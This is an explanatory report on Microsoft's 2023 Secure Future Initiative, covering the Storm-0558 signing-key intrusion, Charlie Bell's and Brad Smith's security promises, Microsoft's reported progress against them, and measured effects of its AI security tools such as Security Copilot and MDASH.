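# Charlie Bell's November 2023 announcement of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

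## What Microsoft published on 2 November 2023, and what led to it

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is Microsoft's company-wide security programme, which it launched on 2 November 2023 and was still running in 2026. Microsoft announced it in an email to its engineers and a post on its policy blog. The email came from Charlie Bell, then head of security, and two other executive vice presidents, Rajesh Jha of Experiences and Devices and Scott Guthrie of Cloud and AI. Microsoft published it on its security blog the same day. Bell told the engineers how their work would change. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote the policy blog post, *A new world of security*, for customers and governments, and devoted much of it to the growth of cyberattacks and what states should do about them.

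Bell had worked at Amazon since 1998, when it bought his software company, and GeekWire's *Cloud wars* describes him as a linchpin of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. In September 2021 he moved to Microsoft, where he took a newly created role overseeing security, compliance, identity and management, according to Bloomberg's *Former Amazon Cloud Executive Joins Microsoft to Lead Security* (2021). He held that role until February 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Hayete Gallot would take over security and that Bell, who wanted to be an engineer again, would work on engineering quality.

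### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a China-based espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials. Neither Bell nor Smith named this attack, though most of their readers had it in mind. Smith came closest, mentioning attacks that summer on cloud infrastructure, "including at Microsoft". Mary Jo Foley (2023) wrote in *It's high time for another sweeping Microsoft security initiative. Or is it?* that it was "probably no coincidence" that the initiative came after the outcry over Storm-0558.

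The group got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to an email account, an identity service checks the password and, if the account has multifactor authentication (MFA), a second proof such as a code from a phone. The service then issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, which the user's browser presents to the mail system. The mail system checks only that the signature is valid and does not ask for the password again, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens in other people's names. Senator Ron Wyden (2023) wrote in a letter to three federal agencies that a strong password and MFA gave the victims no protection, because a forged token skips the login where they are checked.

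Microsoft had created this key for consumer accounts in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why it still worked in 2023. The review was published by the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government panel with members from industry that examined major cyber incidents. The Board found that Microsoft replaced the signing keys for business accounts automatically but seldom replaced those for consumer accounts, which it had to do by hand. In 2021, after a large cloud outage linked to this manual work, the company stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. Microsoft had no alarm to alert the responsible teams to the age of the active keys.

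Even so, a consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. An organisation that buys Microsoft's cloud services gets a tenant, a separate space with its own accounts and settings, and Microsoft signs the tokens for it with a different set of keys. A programming error allowed the consumer key to work there too. In September 2018 Microsoft began to publish the data for checking both kinds of key in one place. Its software libraries could confirm that a signature was genuine, but did not confirm that the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers switched to this shared source in 2022, assumed that the libraries made both checks, and added none of their own. With the 2016 key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could enter practically any mailbox in any tenant on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

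The group used that power sparingly, which Microsoft believes was to avoid detection. The CSRB counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Its victims outside the United States included four government bodies.

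The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 they noticed odd access to the department's mail, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. On 23 June Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was also a victim, but the department had no such licence and so could not review what the intruders had done. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. Ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft's investigators saw that the tokens were signed with the company's own 2016 key.

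### The pressure on Microsoft before November

Wyden sent his letter on 27 July to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and asked them to hold Microsoft responsible for negligence. He objected that a single "skeleton key" could open so many customers' accounts, that Microsoft accepted tokens signed with a key that had expired in 2021, and that neither internal nor outside auditors had noticed. He also asked whether Microsoft had kept the key in a hardware security module, a device built to stop anyone copying the keys inside it. After the SolarWinds attacks of 2020, in which Russian hackers forged credentials in a similar way, Microsoft had blamed customers for not using such devices.

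The following week Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, also criticised Microsoft. His *Microsoft…The Truth Is Even Worse Than You Think* began with Wyden's letter, but the phrase that the press remembered, "grossly irresponsible, if not blatantly negligent", referred to Microsoft's slow repair of a separate flaw in Azure, its cloud platform. Tenable had reported the flaw, which allowed unauthorised access across tenants, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Criticized for 'Grossly Irresponsible' Security Practices* (2023). More than 120 days later, a bank among the affected customers was still exposed, Yoran wrote in a passage that appears in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft is a “Strategic Problem in the Security Space,” Says CEO* (2023). Microsoft answered that its first fix, in June, had dealt with the problem for most customers. In November, The Verge's article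 on the launch, which sec.today reposted, tied the words "blatantly negligent" to a major breach of Azure instead. Bell's promise of faster fixes addresses Yoran's complaint about slow repair much more directly than it addresses Storm-0558.

Wyden had also urged CISA's director to put the case before the CSRB, and on 11 August the Secretary of Homeland Security announced that the Board would review it. The inquiry was still under way when Microsoft launched the initiative. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and the company's security culture inadequate, and its findings became public on 2 April 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*). A month later Microsoft expanded the initiative.

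### How the key was stolen

Microsoft had already published an explanation of the theft, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), dated 6 September. It traced the key to the crash of a signing system in April 2021. The crash produced a crash dump, a file that preserves what a program held in memory when it failed. Such files should not contain keys, but a timing fault let the key into this one, and Microsoft's scans missed it. Staff then moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft itself, and called this sequence "the most probable mechanism".

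The CSRB found no evidence for the central claim in that account, that a crash dump had contained the key. Microsoft had never found such a dump and had shown only that a leak of this kind was technically possible. Its staff told the Board in November 2023 that they had realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate. The company corrected it on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It also withdrew its statement about the timing fault, which had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key.

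Parts of the September account are still accepted. Its explanation of why a consumer key opened business mail agrees with the Board's, and it is correct that Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account. Between April and August 2021, the group had access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. The group had probably compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, some as unlikely as a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and were still working through them when the Board finished its review. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out of the secure environment, and that it could then be accessed through a compromised account.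 The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key.

On 2 November 2023, customers were reading the initiative's promises about signing keys alongside an explanation of the theft that was wrong, and that Microsoft very probably already knew was wrong. Automatic key replacement would have fixed a fault that the Board confirmed, because the stolen key would have been useless in 2023 if it had been retired on schedule. It is harder to say whether stronger storage would have stopped the theft while nobody knows how the attackers got the key.

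### The precedent of Trustworthy Computing

Microsoft had made a similar company-wide promise before. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its products, and in January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the highest priority for all their work. When a feature and a security fix competed, they were to choose security. That effort produced the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in 2004, a year after the Blaster worm had knocked Windows computers offline. The SDL is a set of security steps that Microsoft requires its developers to follow when they build software. Nearly everyone who wrote about the new initiative mentioned this history. Smith compared SFI with Trustworthy Computing, and Redmondmag's *Microsoft Secure Future Initiative Aims To Address Cybersecurity Problems* (2023) described SFI as a kind of update to the older programme.

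### Two lists of three

Smith and Bell describe the same initiative differently. Smith gives it three pillars: AI-based cyber defence, advances in software engineering, and stronger application of international norms. Bell commits the company to engineering work in three areas: software development, identity protection and vulnerability response. He writes that these advances "comprise what we're calling the Secure Future Initiative".

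Bell's whole list falls under Smith's second pillar, where Smith summarises Bell's email as "three key steps" and links to it.

| Pillar in Smith's post | Counterpart in Bell's email |
|---|---|
| AI-based cyber defence | None as a separate part; AI appears as a tool for engineering work |
| Software engineering | Software development, identity protection, vulnerability response |
| International norms | None |

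Bell writes about using AI to help engineers develop software and fix flaws faster. He does not mention the AI "cyber shield" for customers and countries that Smith describes, or treaties and the conduct of states. An email to engineers hardly needs to cover these subjects, but the word "comprise" excludes them from the initiative. Some of the press followed Bell's usage, including TechTarget, which presented the company's new response as three engineering advancements. Whether Microsoft has carried out "the initiative" therefore depends on which list is meant. Bell's includes targets that an outsider could in principle check, such as a 50 percent cut in the time it takes to mitigate cloud vulnerabilities, while Smith's is broader and depends partly on what governments do.

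### Differences between the published texts and the press quotations

*5 Big Microsoft Changes Meant To Improve Its Security*, published by the trade magazine CRN on the day of the launch, quotes several sentences from Bell that are not in the email now on Microsoft's blog. One is a line from the Gates memo, which warned that without trustworthy products people "simply won't be willing — or able" to use Microsoft's other work. According to CRN, Bell added that this "still holds true over two decades later". Gates did write the line, which Risky Business' *Microsoft should look to the past* reproduces from the 2002 memo. The email now on the blog mentions neither Gates nor Trustworthy Computing.

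CRN also reported that Bell promised to speed up the use of CodeQL, a tool that searches code for flaws, "integrated with GitHub Copilot learnings". Copilot is the AI coding assistant of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. CRN's attributions are not fully reliable, since it credits Bell with a sentence about "new advances in fundamental software engineering" that now appears in Smith's post. But The Verge quoted the same words about Copilot, and Smith's post still uses the phrase "As Charlie explains" to introduce a plan to audit and test source code with GitHub Copilot. The current version of Bell's email contains no such plan, though it does promise to deploy CodeQL to all commercial products.

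The Verge's quotations also differ from the current email in other places. Some differences are slight, such as "we know" threats will increase, where the email now has "we anticipate". Another affects the substance. In The Verge's version, Microsoft is moving its "identity platforms" to confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a computer is working on it, and the encryption covers "data governing identities". In the current version, Microsoft is moving its signing keys to a combination of hardware security modules and confidential computing. This promise is narrower and more exact, and relates more closely to what went wrong in the Storm-0558 case.

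CRN quotes Smith promising to "take new steps to ensure more transparent reporting by Microsoft" and to encourage the same across the tech sector. Microsoft's current text contains only the second promise. The missing one is the promise customers could have held the company to, and it would have been awkward to make while the September account of the key theft stood uncorrected. Foley's article, dated the day of the launch, also has only the promise about the sector. She adds that Microsoft would "presumably" set an example with its own incidents, which would be a strange guess if the text she was reading had promised exactly that. But she updated the article in April 2024, so it cannot show how the post read on the first day. Bell's current email includes a general statement that Microsoft "is committed to transparency", in a passage on disclosing vulnerabilities.

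Neither of Microsoft's pages has a revision note, and the blog introduces Bell's text simply as "the internal email sent earlier". No outlet that quoted the other wording explains the difference. Only a copy saved that day could show which version the engineers received.

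## The engineering promises in Bell's email, and whether they were kept

The email now on Microsoft's blog makes ten engineering promises, with six on software development, two on identity protection and two on vulnerability response. Only a few include a number, and none has a firm deadline. Bell told the engineers that milestones would follow "over the coming months and year". Microsoft published an update in March 2024 and full progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

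Microsoft expanded the initiative in May 2024, and by its September 2024 report Bell's three areas had become six. By 2025 the company was tracking 28 objectives within them. Those objectives include only some of Bell's promises, so a missing figure may just mean that Microsoft stopped publishing it. Nearly all the figures come from Microsoft. Paul Robichaux, a specialist in Microsoft's office software, wrote on Practical 365 that it is "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative is working.

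### Software development

When products came out every year or two, a team could complete the SDL's security steps before each release. Cloud services now change daily, sometimes several times a day. Under Bell's "dynamic SDL", security checks would run continuously while engineers write, test, deploy and operate code. By March 2024 Microsoft was calling this "continuous SDL", apparently a new name for the same thing, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Secure Software Development Initiative* (2024).

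Analysis tools send their findings to a compliance engine, which triggers action where necessary and keeps the data as evidence that a team has met a requirement (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft also added six requirements in 2023, retired six and made major changes to 19, though most of that year had passed before Bell wrote. It has not published how many requirements the engine checks or how many services the engine covers, and it concedes that some controls may never be fully automatic.

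Bell also promised to "accelerate and automate" threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone might attack a design. Threat modelling might have caught the flaw behind Storm-0558 if someone had asked what would happen when a consumer key signed a business token. In March 2024 Microsoft said it was investing in new threat modelling capabilities, and its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists threat modelling among the SDL's required steps. Neither statement shows that the work has become faster or more automatic.

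The promise about CodeQL is easier to check. CodeQL examines source code without running it, by turning the code into a database that engineers search for dangerous patterns, such as user input that reaches a database command unchecked. Bell promised to deploy it to "100 percent of commercial products". Four months later, Microsoft's *Enhancing protection* (2024) gave a figure of 86 percent, but this counted code repositories in the company's main commercial groups rather than products. One product can draw on many repositories, so the two percentages may differ considerably. Microsoft expected covering the remaining 14 percent to be a "complex, multi-year journey".

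That is the last coverage figure, as the September 2024 report does not mention CodeQL and Microsoft's summaries of the three later reports give no update. A scan also helps only if engineers act on the results. In a pilot, teams resolved 92 percent of CodeQL's action items "in a timely fashion", which Microsoft did not define. The tool finds only the kinds of mistake that someone has written a search for, so it would have caught the missing check in the mail system only if someone had already thought of that mistake.

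**Memory-safe languages.** In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and their mistakes can let an attacker read or overwrite data. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory that it has already released. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent these errors when the program is compiled or while it runs, according to The National CIO Review's *NSA and CISA Say Memory Safety is Now a National Priority*. Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025) reports that Heartbleed, a memory flaw discovered in 2014, led to the theft of millions of hospital patient records.

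Google's experience suggests that switching to memory-safe languages helps prevent memory errors. Google wrote much of Android's new code in Rust and Java without rewriting all the old code, and by 2024 memory errors had fallen to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities, CPO Magazine reports. Bell promised only to "continue to expand" Microsoft's use of such languages. His list includes C#, which Microsoft created and had used for two decades, so almost any new C# project would satisfy the promise.

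Microsoft gave $1 million to the Rust Foundation in December 2023. *Securing our future* (2025), which summarises the November 2025 report, mentions memory-safe improvements to firmware and drivers. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) adds that new Surface for Business devices have firmware written in Rust. These are real steps, but Microsoft's summaries do not give the share of new code written in memory-safe languages, which would be the useful measure. Memory safety would not have kept Storm-0558 out of business mail, because the flaw that let it in was a logic error.

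**Baseline controls.** Bell promised to automatically apply 99 security controls, in nine areas, to the many tenants Microsoft uses for its own production, testing and office work. Software would also correct any setting that drifted from the baseline, with the goal of "100 percent auto-remediation" and no interruption to services. The need for such controls soon became clear when the Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test tenant account without MFA, as TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* recounts.

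Judging this promise requires the share of tenants that meet all 99 controls and the share of faulty settings that software corrects automatically. Microsoft instead reported that it had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants by September 2024 and 6.3 million by April 2025. Deleting an unused tenant removes a way for attackers to get in, but the count doesn't show how the remaining tenants are configured. The 99 controls do not appear in the September 2024 report or in the summaries of the later ones.

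**Multifactor authentication.** Bell told WIRED that about 34 percent of Microsoft's customers used MFA. Defaults can raise that share because most customers leave them alone. Microsoft turned on security defaults for 20 million customers with free tenants, and 94 percent kept them. It later put more pressure on paying customers. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists a Microsoft notice about enabling MFA by 15 October 2024, and MFA was mandatory for all Azure users by the time of Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025).

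This is the clearest delivery among the software promises, but Azure users are only some of Microsoft's customers, and the company's progress summaries give no newer figure to compare with Bell's 34 percent. The high percentages in those summaries are for Microsoft's own staff and for phishing-resistant MFA, which a fake login page cannot capture. The units also change: 92 percent of employee productivity accounts in April 2025, 99.6 percent of employees and devices that November, and 99.97 percent of user/device pairs in July 2026. For customers of Microsoft 365, the company's office software, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) recommends a free "Baseline Security Mode", which they have to turn on.

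### Identity protection

Bell's two identity promises bear most directly on the Storm-0558 intrusion. The first was to make all of Microsoft use standard identity libraries, the shared code that applications use to obtain login tokens and services use to check them. A library that also checked the type of key would have rejected Storm-0558's forged tokens. But sharing code is not enough by itself, since the mail system already relied on Microsoft's own libraries, which were incomplete.

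In March 2024 Microsoft reported that more than 99 percent of internal login requests between services used the Microsoft Authentication Library, which Bell had named in the email. *Secure Identities*, a Microsoft white paper on the initiative, explains that developers use this library to acquire tokens. This early figure therefore has little bearing on the step that failed in 2023.

In September 2024 Microsoft reported that one standard implementation checked 73 percent of the tokens that Entra ID, its identity service for organisations, issued for the company's own applications. The figure was 90 percent in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the summary of the April report, and more than 94 percent in November 2025. That is close to what Bell promised, but the remainder still matters because an attacker with a forged token needs only one service that checks tokens badly. A little-used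 service with a poor check would also hardly affect the percentage, because busy services account for most of the tokens.

The libraries also include defences against other attacks. Token binding ties a token to a device, so a thief cannot use a copy elsewhere. Continuous access evaluation lets a service end a session early, for example after an administrator disables the account. Neither offers much protection against someone who can sign new tokens. A method more relevant to Storm-0558 uses proprietary data inside Microsoft's tokens to detect forgeries. The company had introduced it in a limited number of services by September 2024.

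**Signing keys.** Bell's other identity promise was to protect the keys themselves. When Microsoft created the key that Storm-0558 later used, an engineer would generate such a key from a secure workstation and then copy it into encrypted storage. *Secure Identities* describes what was to replace this manual work:

- **Hardware security modules (HSMs)** keep the keys off ordinary disks and out of backups.
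- **Confidential computing** encrypts the signing service's memory, so that even someone who controls the host computer cannot read a key in use.
- **Automatic rotation** replaces each key at least every four weeks, with no human access.

Rotation would have made the 2016 key unusable, provided that Microsoft's services rejected retired keys. Even a brand-new stolen key would have worked for only about four weeks, and Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six. HSMs and confidential computing block several ways of copying a key, including through a crash dump, but it is uncertain whether they would have stopped Storm-0558, because the theft is still unexplained. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote only of "attack vectors that we suspect the actor used".

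In March 2024 Microsoft set the end of that year as its deadline for automating both consumer and business keys. It reported in September that it had finished in its public and US government clouds, where HSMs now generate, store and rotate the keys. It had also restricted access to crash dumps from production systems and set up alerts for any interaction with the signing key systems. It did not report how often the keys now change. It still marked the CSRB recommendation on signing keys and token checks as "in progress".

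Microsoft took longer to move token signing to confidential computing. It had moved the service that signs consumer tokens by April 2025 and about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign tokens for Entra ID by November, according to its page on the latest progress. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* (2025) described the two protections as a single completed project. It also repeated the crash-dump theory as fact, a year after Microsoft had corrected it. The promise about signing keys is still the best documented of the ten, and Microsoft has kept most of it by its own account.

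### Vulnerability response

Bell wrote that Microsoft planned to "cut the time it takes to mitigate cloud vulnerabilities by 50 percent". Neither his email nor Smith's post defines that time or gives a starting figure or a deadline. Gupta's companion white paper, *Setting a new standard for faster vulnerability response and security updates*, partly defines the time as running "from confirmation of a vulnerability to a fix" and measures the cut against "the current approach". She doesn't give a number of days for that approach or a deadline for the cut.

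Her description of the process shows how much the measured time depends on the definition. A researcher reports a flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, whose staff reproduce it and assess its severity. Engineers may then build a temporary mitigation that blocks the attack while they work on the underlying fault. They test the full fix, look for variants of the flaw and release the update, which happens at once for cloud services. Measuring from confirmation to a temporary mitigation would leave out a slow first assessment and any further wait for the full fix, which may be much longer. In the case Yoran complained about, Microsoft could have stopped counting at its first fix in June 2023, while at least one bank was still exposed.

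The choice of average also matters. Suppose Microsoft had fixed five flaws in 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180 days, and that after an improvement the same flaws took 5, 10, 15, 60 and 180 days.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle value) | 30 days | 15 days | −50% |
| Mean (the total divided by five) | 60 days | 54 days | −10% |

Microsoft could truthfully announce that it had halved the median repair time, although the two slowest repairs, which leave customers exposed the longest, were no faster.

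Microsoft has published neither average. In September 2024 it reported "improvements" without a figure, and said teams missed their deadlines mainly because of delays in deploying fixes. In April 2025 it reported a "73% success rate" in dealing with cloud vulnerabilities within its reduced time to mitigate but, as CIO Dive pointed out, did not specify the new time limit. The rate means little without that limit. In the invented example, the success rate after the improvement would be 60 percent with a limit of 15 days and 80 percent with a limit of 60.

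The rate was 72 percent in November 2025. Microsoft had by then widened the programme to more products and to less serious flaws, so a steady rate could still reflect an improvement. The workload is also growing. Microsoft (2026) reported that AI tools were finding more flaws and making its security releases larger.

Microsoft's *Accelerate vulnerability mitigation*, a guide for customers, describes the 73 percent as the share of vulnerabilities for which the company reduced the time, which is a different claim from meeting a deadline. In the same guide, Microsoft advises customers to track their average time to mitigate serious flaws, a figure it does not publish for itself. On an undated page about its built-in security, Microsoft says "We're mitigating vulnerabilities 50% faster" but gives no data. That page lists the 2023 edition of an annual report as the latest, so it probably dates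 from soon after the launch, when Microsoft could hardly have known whether the claim was true.

Outside evidence does not show whether Microsoft now repairs flaws faster. SecurityWeek wrote in 2025 that Microsoft "continues to struggle with faulty and incomplete patches", and a fast patch is of little use if it doesn't work. TechTarget's *Microsoft critical vulnerabilities doubled in 2025* (2026) lists an industry report of 157 critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, up from 78. That count measures how many flaws became public, not how fast Microsoft repaired them. Part of the rise may come from greater openness, since Microsoft began in 2024 to publish critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act.

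Bell's last promise was to take "a more public stance" against technology companies that make outside researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, which can stop them from publishing the flaws they find. He wanted every major cloud provider to take the same approach. The promise did not change Microsoft's own practice. Gupta describes its "no-NDA policy" as long established, and suggests that it may have made the company seem to have more vulnerabilities than its rivals. A public campaign or a competitor dropping such agreements would be evidence of success, but Microsoft reported neither in September 2024 or in its summaries of the later reports. It did publish more about its own flaws, including 53 cloud vulnerabilities that required no action from customers, published between January and November 2025.

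### The promises and the latest figures

"Not tracked" marks a promise for which Microsoft gives no figure in its September 2024 report or in its summaries of the later ones.

| Promise | What would show that Microsoft kept it | Latest reported figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic SDL | Share of requirements or services under continuous checks | None. **Not tracked** | – |
| Automated threat modelling | Share of designs that automated tools cover | None. **Not tracked** | – |
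| CodeQL on 100% of commercial products | Share of products scanned | 86% of repositories in the main commercial groups. **Not tracked since** | Microsoft, March 2024 |
| More use of memory-safe languages | Share of new code in such languages | No share; Rust firmware on new Surface for Business devices | Microsoft, July 2026 |
| 99 baseline controls on internal tenants | Share of tenants that meet all 99; share of faulty settings corrected automatically | None. **Not tracked** | – |
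| Wider MFA defaults | Share of customers using MFA | No newer share than Bell's 34%; MFA mandatory for all Azure users | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Standard identity libraries | Share of tokens that standard code checks | More than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Signing keys: HSMs and automatic rotation | All keys in HSMs; time between replacements | Complete in public and US government clouds; no interval given | Microsoft, September 2024 |
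| Signing keys: confidential computing | Share of signing systems moved | About 95% of virtual machines for Entra ID | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| 50% cut in time to mitigate cloud vulnerabilities | Median and mean days, before and after | No times; 72% "success rate" against an unstated limit. **The 50% itself is not tracked** | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Public stance against non-disclosure agreements | A public campaign; changes at other cloud providers | None. **Not tracked** | – |

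## AI-based defence and international norms in Smith's post

Unlike Bell's email, Smith's first and third pillars set no targets. The first depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and the third depends on what governments do.

### The argument for AI-based defence

Smith wrote on Microsoft's policy blog that the company received more than 65 trillion signals a day from devices and services, too many for the whole human race to check for signs of an attack. That came to about 8,000 a day for each of the world's eight billion people. The world was also short of more than three million trained security staff. Smith argued that attackers were so fast and so numerous that organisations needed AI to stop them "at machine speed".

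This is a good argument for automation, but it does not show that AI will catch the attacks that matter most. A hand-written rule caught Storm-0558, and AI could not have helped the Commerce Department, which did not have the logs to analyse.

Smith made five offers:

- Microsoft's threat intelligence teams would use AI to detect and analyse attacks, and customers would get the same capabilities through its security products.
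- Security Copilot, an AI assistant, would help analysts investigate and respond to attacks.
- Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would use AI to block attacks on laptops, phones and servers.
- Microsoft would apply its Responsible AI principles, with safety and security safeguards, to the AI in its own services.
- Microsoft would build a "cyber shield" with the Australian Signals Directorate, an Australian government agency, as part of a $3.2 billion investment in the country that it had announced the week before.

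Smith presented much of this as work that Microsoft would "continue to accelerate", so it is hard to tell what the initiative added. The offer on devices also depends on device management as well as AI, because Defender protects a device only once the organisation manages it. More than 80 percent of successful ransomware attacks came from devices that the victim's organisation did not manage.

The Australian project was to be a model for an "AI-based cyber shield" that would protect customers and countries around the world. Smith did not say what the shield would consist of or when it would be ready. Microsoft's *Shaping Global Policy for a Secure Future*, an undated paper apparently from the second half of 2025, describes a European programme that shares AI-based threat intelligence with governments. This is useful, but governments still have to act on the intelligence.

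### How Security Copilot works

Security software records what happens on an organisation's network, raises alerts about suspicious events and groups related alerts into incidents. Analysts then work through the incidents, but there are usually more than they can handle. Smith wrote that Security Copilot combined a large language model, which can interpret questions and answer them in ordinary language, with a security-specific model that had various skills and drew on Microsoft's threat intelligence. He did not explain which tasks each model handled.

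According to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), Copilot summarises an incident that an analyst would otherwise piece together from separate alerts, suggests a response, explains what a malicious script does and turns a plain-language request into a search of the logs. By then Microsoft was describing the product as "a specialized language model with security-specific capabilities", which may mean that it no longer used two models.

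### Ukraine as evidence

Smith's main evidence that defence can outpace attack was the war in Ukraine. He wrote that the war had shown that technology companies could build defences "stronger than advanced offensive threats", and that AI had defeated some Russian cyberattacks before any person noticed them. He named none of these attacks and did not say how many others had succeeded. Defenders may also learn of successful espionage late or never, and Microsoft had recently learned of one such case late.

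Smith also credited Ukraine's defence to its government, corporate investment and help from allies. The example shows what a well-supported defender can do, but not how much of the success came from AI. Smith described hospitals, schools and local governments as ransomware's newer targets, and they have far less support. The defences that worked in 2022 and 2023 also had not faced attackers with the AI models of 2026.

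### Measured effects of Security Copilot

The published measurements of Security Copilot described here all come from Microsoft's own researchers. Bono and colleagues compared how incident resolution times changed at 89 organisations that adopted it in 2024 and at 88 similar ones that did not. Three months after adoption, the adopters' times had fallen by about 30 percent relative to the others. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months and was barely significant at three months (p = 0.049).

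The researchers concede that they cannot prove Copilot caused the improvement. An organisation with a bigger budget, for example, might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. They also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve from the main analysis, although a two-day limit gave a similar result. Either limit would have excluded an investigation as long as the one into Storm-0558.

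A randomised trial avoids the budget problem because participants get the tool at random. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), administrators with Copilot were about 35 percent more accurate and 30 percent faster than those without it, but they were doing set tasks rather than dealing with live attacks.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a newer product that works with less supervision. When employees report suspicious emails, the agent closes the ones it judges harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. In a trial with 167 professional analysts, those using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they didn't have to read the harmless ones.

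The 6.5 figure comes from a set of 93 emails on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono also calculated the result for an agent that misses one malicious email in five, a rate close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Of every 100 malicious emails, such an agent would flag 80, and the analysts would confirm about 70. Analysts working without the agent found 79. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the agent either increased or reduced the number of threats caught.

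In the trial, analysts missed 46 percent of the malicious emails that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with 17 percent for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts review the emails the agent has cleared. Skipping that review saves a lot of time, but a malicious email that the agent clears may then never reach an analyst.

### MDASH and the search for flaws

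Microsoft's most impressive AI results since 2023 have been in finding software flaws, whereas Smith's first pillar was mostly about spotting attacks. MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", looks for flaws so that Microsoft can fix them before anyone exploits them. Smith put the use of AI to check code under his second pillar.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out parts of a task. The system first indexes the code and identifies where an attacker could reach it. Some agents then look for possible flaws, and others generate arguments for and against each finding. MDASH merges duplicate findings and, where it can, builds an input that triggers the flaw to prove it is real.

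With its help, Microsoft's researchers found 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical. One was in the service that sets up encrypted connections for some private networks. An attacker with no password could send two packets that made the service release the same block of memory twice, then use this to take control of the machine. The mistake spanned six source files, and the best clue to it was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code.

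MDASH also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished test program, with no false alarms. It rediscovered 27 of 28 old flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. Microsoft cautions that these tests on old flaws do not predict how many new ones the system will find.

MDASH scored 88.45 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws, about five points ahead of the next entry. Microsoft ran the test itself, at a setting that gives the system both the faulty code and a description of the flaw. The score therefore measures how well MDASH reproduces known flaws, which is easier than finding unknown ones. The 16 Windows flaws are better evidence that it can find unknown flaws, because it found them without being told where to look.

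Microsoft soon put MDASH to wider use. *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (Endicott, 2026) reports that the company was deploying the system across Windows in July 2026. Microsoft also built a specialist model for MDASH, according to CircleID's *Microsoft Launches AI Cybersecurity Model to Boost MDASH Performance and Cut Costs*. In September, the company brought MDASH to US government agencies, as *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) announced.

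### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them, and that the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably.

Microsoft's view has become less optimistic. In its 2025 policy paper, Microsoft wrote that defenders were using generative AI "to shift the balance in their favor". In October 2025, its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) called for "modern defenses leveraging AI". In July 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that attackers were using the most capable AI models to find vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, though it still expected AI to turn this change to defenders' advantage. In October 2026, its *Digital Defense Report* warned that attackers were getting the benefits of AI first, according to Coker's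 *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026).

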